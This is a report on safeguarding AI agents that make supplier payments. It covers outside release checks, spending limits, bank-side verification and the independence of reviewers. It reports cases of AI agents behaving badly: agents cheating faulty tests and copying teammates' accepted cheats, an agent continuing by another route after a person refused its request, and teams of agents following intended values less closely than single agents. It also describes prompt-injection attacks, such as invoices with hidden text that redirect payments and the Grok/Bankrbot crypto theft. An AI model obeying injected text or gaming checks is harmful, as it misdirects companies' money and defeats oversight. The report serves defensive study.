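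When the only person who can approve a transaction has already done an earlier step, one solution is to let another authorised person repeat that step and take it over. For example, if the owner entered an invoice and is the only one who can approve it, the bookkeeper can check the entry and sign for it, so that the owner can approve the invoice. This still takes two people, but they don't both have to be there at the start.

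Companies that can't separate two duties usually rely on compensating controls, which are other checks meant to reduce the same risk. The owner might get statements directly from the bank, or an outside accountant might do the monthly reconciliation. Most of these controls are detective, so they work better for a wrong ledger entry than for a payment to an impostor. They can also lapse when people are busy. Mastering SAP describes an older SAP tool that alerts the company when a user carries out two conflicting actions or when staff fail to run the reports meant to compensate for a conflict.

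Small companies can also choose which tasks need a person. Suppose a company makes 200 payments a month and gets three requests to change bank details. Checking every payment for two minutes would take almost seven hours, while confirming each request with a ten-minute call would take half an hour. The owner could make the calls and be the only one able to change bank details. An agent could prepare the payments and release them up to a limit set at the bank, and the bookkeeper could reconcile them.

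Nash and Poland describe a banking device that concentrated people's attention in a similar way. Any clerk could type in a payment instruction without a password. Two officers from separate teams then had to approve the instruction before the device would produce the code that proved it was genuine. Several thousand were in use by 1990, and auditors widely accepted them. An agent could do the clerk's typing in such a system, provided it never obtained the officers' passwords.

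## Which automatic checks can stop a bad payment before it leaves?

The most useful automatic checks compare a payment request with records the agent cannot change, such as the supplier's approved bank account, the purchase order and the list of invoices already paid. These comparisons, combined with limits on amounts, can stop most unit errors, duplicate payments and payments to an impostor's account, but not payment of a false invoice that matches every record.

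### Why the deciding check belongs outside the model

A company can tell an agent in its prompt to pay only approved suppliers, but the agent reads that instruction along with emails and invoices, and may follow a forged message instead. In their reference architecture for business software, Yu and colleagues therefore let the model choose the next step but have conventional software authorise it and carry it out. If the agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, the software checks again on Friday that the payment is authorised, because the company may have blocked the supplier in the meantime.

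Some companies also use filters that screen text for suspicious instructions. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) warns that these filters can miss things and recommends enforcing important prohibitions, where feasible, in ways that don't depend on the agent's interpretation.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a theft of about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. An attacker got the chatbot Grok to decode a message containing a hidden transfer instruction and pass it to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a wallet, which sent the tokens. A check on the recipient and amount would have given the same result however the attacker had persuaded the two agents. It would also have worked on the Lobstar Wilde transfer, which involved no attack. But in the Grok theft, the attacker had first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that widened its permissions, so a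 limit is only useful if outsiders can't raise it.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much difference an outside check makes. People in a public contest with prize money wrote 4,371 attacks on an agent at a simulated bank, and Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Where the bank's policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With an ordinary program checking each transfer, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of them still included a payment to an allowed recipient.

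The check is still useful despite a failure rate of only 0.2%. One contest session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures, so the average is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do after finding a method that works. Most of the failures came from forged records showing that the payee had already passed verification. These records worked against seven of the 14 models but had no effect on the program, which compared the actual recipient with the approved list.

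Five models never paid a forbidden recipient. Attacks that worked on one model usually failed on the others, so switching models may protect a company from a known attack without making it safer against new ones. Uchibeke's company makes the check. The study included no legitimate payment requests, so it can't show how often the check would refuse them.

An outside check also fails if the agent has another route to the money. Kodathala (2026, *aiAuthZ*) tested two agent systems that still had their own tools for running commands and reaching the web. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the outside check. Kodathala's strongest remedy, like Zhou and Zhang's, is to keep passwords and keys away from the agent.

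### Prompt-injection tests on banking tasks

Much of the published evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced in 2024. Its banking suite has 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks such as paying a bill, and 9 attacker goals, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. Testers also run the tasks without an attack to measure how much legitimate work a defence prevents.

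AgentDojo's original attacks use fixed text, so a defence can do well by recognising the wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the attacks, guided only by how often earlier versions had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences that look like injected instructions, had stopped every original attack on banking tasks with GPT-4o mini, but 56% of the rewritten attacks got through. One rewritten attack read like ordinary billing information, so the filter removed nothing.

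Progent and CaMeL restrict what the agent can do. Progent has a language model write a set of permitted tool calls for each task, and an ordinary program blocks any others. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while another model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted material. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the call's values came from.

The table shows Ma and colleagues' results on the banking suite with rewritten attacks. The last three columns show how many of the 16 tasks were completed when there was no attack.

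| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, Progent | Tasks done, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 10.4% | 0% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0% | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 13.2% | 6.9% | 0% | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 9 | 9 | 7 |

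CaMeL stopped every attack, but with DeepSeek v4 Flash it prevented nine of the 15 tasks the model could otherwise do. A newer defence, ROPE, blocks a sensitive value, such as an account number, if it came from untrusted content. ROPE also stopped every attack with DeepSeek v4 Flash, and the model completed 13 tasks. Differences of one or two tasks may be due to chance, and Ma and several co-authors built ROPE themselves.

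In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared Progent with their own system, also called NOMOS, which turns a written policy into fixed rules. They used the original attack and Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. Progent cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. NOMOS cut attack success to zero, and completion fell to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, the difference in completion between the two systems was not statistically significant.

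The Progent paper had reported a better result for its own system across the whole benchmark, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and three percentage points fewer tasks completed. The CaMeL paper also reported a loss of only seven points in its main configuration. The number of tasks lost to a defence evidently depends a good deal on the model and the tasks, so a company should measure the loss on its own payments.

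Progent's remaining failures in the comparison came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the recipient's account, so rules derived from the request couldn't specify it. NOMOS allowed payments only to payees that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. This rule blocked payments to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to a known payee, which the rule allowed. A vendor master avoids part of this problem because it supplies an approved account even when the request doesn't name one.

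Newer models resist the original attack much better. Kodathala ran Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 banking cases each, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. But Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks when the attack text was present and all of them when it was absent, so an attacker who can't steal a payment may still be able to delay it. The models did make seven tool calls that served the attacker, and Kodathala's list of known payees blocked all seven. The list also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, which cut completion of attack-free tasks from 100% to 80% for both models.

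An agent can also score well because it delays payments. In the default trials in *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the model often put off payments whose details were incomplete. A company that tells its agent to stop asking questions may remove that protection.

### A release procedure

A release program sits between the agent and the bank, and the agent has no access to its rules. For a supplier payment, it could work like this:

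1. Authenticate the agent. The program confirms which agent sent the request and which user it is working for.
2. Accept only a structured request, with fields for the supplier, invoice number, bank account, amount, currency and payment date. The agent's written reasons have no effect.
3. Compare the account with the supplier's approved bank details in the vendor master.
4. Match the request with the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice, and with the amount still owed.
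5. Search paid and pending invoices for duplicates.
6. Apply limits to the single payment, to the total over a period and to the number of payments.
7. Apply fixed rules on which payments need a person's approval, and wait for it where they do.
8. Bind the approval to the exact payee, amount, currency and date. A change to any of them cancels it.
9. Release the payment once, and mark the approval as used.
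10. Refuse the payment if any of these checks is unavailable.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes a monitor that can require a value to come from a particular source, and refuses the call if the agent hasn't consulted that source in the current session. Fabrikam could make its account check stricter by requiring every account number to come from the vendor master. A number copied from an email would then fail, even if the email looked genuine.

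Approval can cover a batch of payments or a single one. In *MasDrift* (2026)'s vendor-payment example, the agent is allowed to retrieve purchase orders and receiving records, look for anomalies and draft a batch. It can issue the payments and post them to the ledger only after the user explicitly approves the batch.

The way rules combine also matters. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment system that checks amounts, times and approved addresses in a fixed order, and sends a request to a person if no policy permits it. When several policies cover the same agent, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so a broad policy can override stricter ones. AESP requires human authorisation for any change that widens an agent's permissions. For supplier payments, requiring each request to pass every applicable limit would be safer still.

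### Limits on amounts and numbers

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes software that caps each small automatic online payment, the total over the past 24 hours and the total to each recipient's site. The caps on totals guard against many small payments adding up, as Knight Capital's trades did. A rolling 24-hour cap is better than one that resets at midnight, which lets an agent use up two days' limits within a few minutes.

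Limits on the number of payments can catch some combinations that limits on amounts allow. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Suppose Fabrikam owes one supplier $12,000 and three others $4,000 each, and any of them may be about to change banks. Fabrikam approves both an old and a new account for each supplier but expects at most one supplier to switch.

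A cap on the total paid to new accounts must be at least $12,000, or the largest supplier couldn't switch accounts. If that supplier does switch, a compromised agent could send the supplier's $12,000 to its old account and the three $4,000 payments to the other suppliers' new accounts. All $24,000 would go to the wrong accounts without exceeding the cap. If Fabrikam instead allowed only one payment to a new account, the agent could misdirect at most $16,000.

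More generally, suppose at most *q* payments may switch, and let *H* be the total of the *q* largest payments. With a limit on the number of switches, the largest total that can go wrong is *H* plus the next *q* largest payments. With an amount cap, it is *H* plus the largest combination of the remaining payments that fits within *H*. The amount cap therefore lets more money go wrong when many small payments together fit under it.

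No limit can remove the last $16,000 of risk in the example without blocking a legitimate plan. The agent could submit the plan in which one of the smaller suppliers switches, and each payment in it would have an approved account, the right amount and a valid signature. To detect a wrong plan, the program would need data showing which supplier had actually switched. Checking the vendor master again removes this risk if the payments can wait. Otherwise, limiting the number of switches helps modestly. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on adapted payment data, it cut the worst-case loss by 10% to 17% in one setting and by less than 3% in another.

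### Releasing once and refusing safely

A payment can go out twice if the connection fails after the bank receives the instruction but before it confirms. The release program can't determine whether the payment went through, and an agent told to get the invoice paid may try again. The implementation in *APEX* (2026) uses signed permissions that expire and work only once, and it handles retries without repeating the payment. For a bank transfer, the program should either retry with the same reference number, if the bank rejects repeated references, or check the payment's status with the bank first.

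Refusing payments when a check is unavailable can be difficult. Stantchev's software blocks a payment if its filter for personal data fails. But if it loses contact with the shared record it uses to detect duplicates, it falls back on a record in its own memory. That keeps payments moving, but one copy of the program may repeat a payment that another has already made. That risk may be acceptable for payments of a few cents, but for a $5,000 invoice it is usually better to wait until the shared record is available again.

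### Three requests to the release program

Suppose Contoso writes the total on its invoice as 5,000.000, with three decimal places, and Fabrikam's agent reads it as five million. The agent's identity, the request format and the bank account are correct, so the request passes the first three steps. Document matching stops it because the purchase order is for $5,000. If the payment had no purchase order, a $10,000 cap would stop it. Both checks must block the payment with no option to override, since Citigroup's trader was able to override a long list of warnings.

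A payment to a changed bank account fails at an earlier check. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice with hidden text that makes an agent replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. If Fabrikam's agent asks to pay Contoso's $5,000 to the attacker's account, the vendor master check blocks the payment. The request should then go to someone who can call Contoso on a known number. But if an employee has already updated the vendor master because of a forged letter, the attacker's account counts as approved and the payment passes.

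Suppose Fabrikam has a purchase order with a consultancy it has used for years, for 40 hours a month at $120 an hour. In March the consultancy works 25 hours but bills for 40, and a manager confirms the hours from the consultancy's own timesheet. The request for $4,800 has the right account, matching documents, a new invoice number and an amount within every limit, so the program pays it and Fabrikam loses $1,800.

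*Progent* (2025) leaves some comparable attacks out of its tests because someone who controls the source of the information can mislead a person as easily as they can mislead an agent. Excluding these attacks is reasonable when comparing defences against prompt injection, but Fabrikam still loses the money. Only someone who knew how much work the consultancy had done could stop this payment.

### Checks at the bank

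A bank can check some things that the payer can't. Payee-name verification compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account and shows the payer whether they match before the money leaves. It can catch an impostor whose account is in an unrelated name, but it would have been much weaker against Rimasauskas, who registered a company with the same name as the real supplier.

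Britain's largest banks introduced this check in 2020 under the name Confirmation of Payee. The trade body UK Finance reported that losses from invoice and mandate scams, in which a fraudster diverts money meant for a genuine payee, fell from about £114 million in 2019 to £69 million in 2020. Total losses from scams in which the victim authorised the payment rose by about 5%. This would be expected if the check stopped diverted payments and fraudsters moved to other scams. But the pandemic also changed how companies did business that year, so the check may not explain the whole fall.

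Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer name verification for euro transfers. Business customers can opt out for payments they submit in bulk, which is how many companies pay their suppliers, so a company should find out whether it has opted out. In Britain and the euro area, the payer can usually go ahead despite a mismatch. An agent should not have that choice, so the release program should block the payment when there is a mismatch.

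Positive pay is a service that US banks offer mainly for cheques. The company sends the bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank pays only those that match and asks the company about any others. This works well against forged and altered cheques. If an agent creates both the payment and the list, however, its mistakes will appear on both and the bank will find no mismatch. The list should therefore come from the approved invoices in the ERP system.

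A holding period gives people time to stop a payment after approval, but it is only useful if someone checks the payment during that time. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A company can also set its own hold, such as two days before the first payment to a changed account, and use the supplier's old contact details to tell them about the change.

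### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for agents that buy things on a user's behalf. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Users can approve a particular purchase if they are present, or approve limits in advance if the agent will buy something later on its own. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes a similar design with an example in which an agent may buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named seller before a set date.

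A valid signature on the purchase terms shows that someone with the user's key approved them and that nobody has changed them since. A seller or payment service can then refuse a purchase of four units, or one at $120, if the terms don't allow it. This works like binding an approval to a payment, but it lets separate companies check the terms without relying on the agent's account of them.

The mandate doesn't show that the purchase was a good idea, or even that the user wanted it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AP2, notes that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced it. Misleading text from a seller could lead an agent to choose the wrong product, and the transaction would still be valid. Acharya also concedes that an agent can act undesirably within its permitted scope. For example, an agent with a mandate to spend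 up to $5,000 on office chairs could buy 20 unneeded chairs without exceeding that mandate.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate even if nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

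AP2 can supply some of that connection, as Luitel acknowledges, because its records can show the limits the user approved and the information each party received. But it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. A company paying suppliers also needs a purchase order and evidence of delivery, because a mandate can prove that the agent had authority to pay $5,000 without proving that the company owed it.

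### What prevention costs

The checks take almost no time. Kodathala's policy check added at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model took more than a second to respond. The delay comes from people sorting out the payments the checks block.

Suppose a company makes 20,000 payments a year and its checks wrongly hold 1% of them. At 15 minutes each, those 200 payments would take 50 hours to clear, or $2,000 of work at $40 an hour. Some suppliers give a 2% discount for payment within ten days, worth $100 on a $5,000 invoice. If half the held payments each missed a $100 discount, the company would lose another $10,000. To cover these costs, excluding software, the checks would need to prevent three unrecoverable $5,000 payments each year.

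The AgentDojo results are a poor guide to the real rate of wrongly held payments, which could be well above or below 1%. One refused payment to a new payee makes a large difference in a small test, but most companies pay the same suppliers repeatedly. They can also approve a new supplier's bank details when they place the first order, so the check doesn't delay the first invoice.

Badly written rules can do much more harm. When Yu, Kim and Choi had a language model turn written policies into rules, one rule required users to authenticate before any action, so it blocked the tools that authenticated them. Their automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline. The researchers also replayed their rules over records of earlier work and found one that refused 96% of one tool's calls in runs where the agent had done its task correctly. Fabrikam could replay a new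 rule over last year's good payments before turning it on.

When the checks wrongly hold a payment, staff come under pressure to override them. If a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, a manager may raise the agent's limit to get one invoice paid and forget to lower it again. An exception should cover only that payment and expire once the bank has paid it. The program that runs the checks should also give a specific reason for each refusal, so that staff can fix the problem. If the goods receipt for an order of computers is missing, for example, someone in the warehouse can count the computers and post the receipt, and the payment can then go through without an override.

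## How much does a second reviewer add, human or machine?

A second reviewer adds a lot unless it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, both miss the same payment 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time, so two or three out of 1,000 bad payments would get through instead of 50.

Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of bad payments, and 30% of those misses have a shared cause, such as a forged letter that would fool anyone who read it. Both reviewers then miss the same 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of bad payments. Their other misses, 3.5% each, are independent and coincide on 3.5% × 3.5%, or about 0.1%. In total, both miss about 1.6%, more than six times the 0.25% they would both miss if all their misses were independent.

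Reliability engineers call this a common-cause model and use it for backup equipment. Two pumps that rarely break down can still stop at the same time if they share a power supply. The 5% and 30% are illustrative, because no published study appears to measure either figure for people or models reviewing an AI agent's payments.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two reviewers | Missed by three reviewers |
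|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 30% | 1.62% | 1.50% |
| 60% | 3.04% | 3.00% |

A third reviewer with the same blind spots adds almost nothing, since most of the remaining misses come from the common cause.

### When a second person doesn't help

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Both groups had instruments that showed the event.

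In a follow-up study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events the aid did not report and to follow its wrong instructions.

The four-eyes principle requires two people to approve a decision. The economist Jan Schikora tested it in a laboratory bribery game in 2011 and found more corruption when two people decided together than when one decided alone. His result concerns people with something to gain, so it bears more on collusion than on honest mistakes. Hospital research is more relevant to honest mistakes. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine, and reported in 2021 that compulsory double-checking was not clearly associated with fewer errors. The second nurse usually knew the first nurse's answer before checking.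 Citibank's reviewers on the Revlon payment had a similar problem, because they shared the preparer's misunderstanding of the software.

A second reviewer can make things worse if each person relaxes because the other is there. If each misses 15% of bad payments instead of 5%, and 30% of those misses have a common cause, the pair misses 5.6% of bad payments, more than the 5% that one attentive reviewer would miss alone.

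### How often people approve what an agent asks

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than routine prompts.

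Anthropic also tested how closely people read permission prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

People refused only six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed. Adding human review to the AI reviewer would have cut misses from 116 to 110, while adding the AI reviewer to human review would have cut them from 910 to 110. If the two had made errors independently, they would still have missed about 100 of the same commands, so common causes explain little of the overlap. The people added almost nothing because they approved nearly every command.

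Anthropic makes the AI reviewer. The testers were not protecting their own work or money, and a treasurer would presumably check a $2 million transfer more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% is still a warning for a company whose staff approve hundreds of small payments in a row.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent running errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. People who had to review every action approved these seven 40% of the time, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. In another group, a model screened the actions first and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, so reducing the number of prompts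 did not by itself produce more refusals.

Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, in which case approving it was not a mistake. This explanation is weaker for a company, because an employee who wants a purchase nobody ordered usually has no authority to accept it.

Approval prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A payment prompt should therefore show the payee, the amount and any recent change of bank account, rather than the name of the software function the agent would run.

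Workload also limits how much a human reviewer can add. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 approvals a day take almost 17 hours, more than two full working days. One person working eight hours without a break would have about 14 seconds per payment. If fixed rules cleared 98% of the payments, the same 17 hours would allow 25 minutes for each of the remaining 40, enough time to telephone a supplier.

### Different models, same mistakes

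AI reviewers don't get tired, but they often fail on the same cases as the agents they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the paying agent and its reviewer may therefore reduce mistakes but make the two more likely to share those that remain.

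In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the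 expected number would have been less than one. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges.

If two payment reviewers each missed 5% of bad payments and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, about 2.1% of bad payments would get past both, somewhat more than in the 30% example. However, Kohli's sentences are often ambiguous, whereas an account number either matches the record or doesn't. Payment reviewers might share fewer misses on such plain facts and more on a persuasive false invoice.

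A reviewer may also favour the paying agent if both use the same model. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models can rate their own text above text that people consider equally good. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same provider. Shared errors alone can cause this, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct.

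### Cheating that spreads

The agents in these comparisons answered separately, but in a company they may read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when they do, in 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents. In the main set-up, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

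When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated anyway. A reviewer can therefore catch almost every violation without stopping other agents from trying the same thing. The result doesn't prove that seeing rejected cheats led agents to cheat, because in a separate experiment 33% cheated before they had anything to copy, after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

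Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning once the record marked the cheat as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often payment agents would cheat. But a payment agent faces a similar choice when an invoice is blocked, since it can report the missing goods receipt or post a false one itself. If its log contains another agent's false receipt followed by "paid", the log shows it how to cheat and suggests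 that this is allowed. A company could keep such examples out of the records that agents read, although Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading.

### Checks that nobody owns

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed the intended values less closely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

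One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases, but the cost limit made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and spending less. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points, so testing on one task would have poorly predicted the result on the other.

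Srinivasan and colleagues tried requiring a reviewer's approval for each part of the work. They used dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager, and in some versions told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents. Teams tested the finished sepsis software less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, though the link was weaker for the recommender.

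The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level. On the recommender task, it brought teams close to that level for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

The study covered only Claude models, and balancing patients against costs is very different from checking an invoice. The closest parallel is a payment where one agent checks the price, another the quantity and a third the account, but nobody asks why Fabrikam is buying 400 computers for 30 employees. Somebody should be responsible for asking that question and able to stop the payment. But a payments version of the safety lead should not be free to change every record, because that would undo segregation of duties.

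### What makes a review independent

New information probably helps more than another opinion. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims, some with altered numbers or names. All three accepted the same altered number about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same altered name 18 times as often. When the models received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim. This was a best case, because the references were always right. For a payment, the reference might be a vendor master or purchase order that the paying agent cannot change. If the vendor master itself may be wrong, the new information has to come from calling the supplier on a number already on file.

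A fixed rule or a different kind of check is also less likely to repeat a model's misreading. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that replacing one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on votes that had split 4–3. COSO's methods for validating AI output include comparing it with the output of independent models or fixed algorithms. Because models share so many errors, a fixed algorithm is the better choice when a rule can settle the question, such as whether a payment exceeds the amount owed.

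The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing anyone else's. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that false verdicts attributed to fellow judges can mislead a panel. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Including these made the reviewer worse at catching actions the user had not authorised. Without them, though, the reviewer can't tell where the agent got a value, so a payment reviewer should get the account number's history directly from the ERP system.

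A human reviewer has to be able to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. In a payments department, a refusal should block the payment by every route, and the reviewer's manager should not treat the delay as poor performance.

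### The case for a cheap second reviewer

A second reviewer that shares some of the first one's blind spots can still be worth having. In the 30% example, it cuts misses from 5% to 1.6%, a reduction of about two-thirds.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments a year, 100 of them are bad, and each bad payment that gets through permanently loses the company $5,000. The first reviewer misses five bad payments, and a second reviewer reduces the misses to about 1.6, saving nearly $17,000 a year. A person who spent 30 seconds on every payment at $40 an hour would cost about $33,000. An AI reviewer at one cent per payment would cost $1,000. If it also wrongly held 0.4% of payments, and each took 15 minutes to clear, clearing them would add $4,000.

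On these assumptions, the AI reviewer pays for itself even if almost 80% of its misses have a common cause, while a human reviewer costs more than they save at 30%. But the calculation averages over all bad payments, and forged changes of bank details are atypical. An impostor writes the letter to fool whoever reads it, so nearly all the misses on such letters may have a common cause. For those few payments, a ten-minute call costs under $7 at the same wage and could save the full $5,000.

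## What can be detected after payment, and how soon?

Some bad payments will get past every rule and reviewer, and the company has to find them in its records. Within a day, it can spot a payment that is missing from the ledger. But a false invoice that somebody recorded and paid in the normal way may take months to find, because the most common checks look for mismatches between records, and in this case the records agree.

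The time it takes to notice a bad payment includes the wait for the next check and the wait for someone to look at the result. Suppose Fabrikam reconciles its bank account five days after the end of each 30-day month. By then, a payment from the last day of the month is five days old and one from the first day is 34 days old, so the average age is almost 20 days. Daily reconciliation cuts the average to about a day if somebody reads the list of differences every day.

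The table compares the main methods. The timings are rough, because each company sets its own schedule.

| Method | What it compares | How often | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | Ledger and bank statement | Daily to monthly | Recorded payment of a false invoice |
| Supplier-statement reconciliation | The company's record of a supplier and the supplier's own | Monthly, often for large suppliers only | Bill for work the supplier never did |
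| Duplicate-payment search | Paid invoices with one another | Nightly to yearly | False invoice that arrives once |
| Continuous monitoring | New ERP entries and fixed rules | Every few minutes to daily | Anything no rule describes, or outside the ERP system |
| Anomaly scoring | Each entry and the usual pattern | Daily to yearly | Bad payment that looks ordinary |
| Sampling | A few payments and their source documents | Monthly to yearly | Most rare errors |
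| Complaints and tips | What a person knows and what the company did | Whenever someone speaks up | Loss that nobody notices |

### Why a reconciliation can pass a fraud

In a bank reconciliation, a person or program tries to match each cash entry in the ledger with a line on the bank statement. Some unmatched items are harmless, such as a cheque the supplier hasn't cashed yet. Others reveal a payment that someone made outside the ERP system, an amount that changed after approval, or a transfer the bank made twice.

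Suppose an impostor bills Fabrikam $5,000 for computer maintenance that never happened, and an agent approves the invoice. The ledger and the bank statement agree because both record the same $5,000 payment, but neither shows whether the maintenance took place. Asking the office manager whether anyone came to service the computers would expose the fraud.

Detecting other frauds takes different evidence. If Fabrikam pays Contoso's genuine invoice into an impostor's account, as Google and Facebook did with their supplier's invoices, a statement from Contoso will show $5,000 still unpaid. But a supplier statement wouldn't expose the consultancy that billed 40 hours for 25 hours of work, because the consultancy's books also show 40 hours. Fabrikam would need evidence such as building access records or the project's work log.

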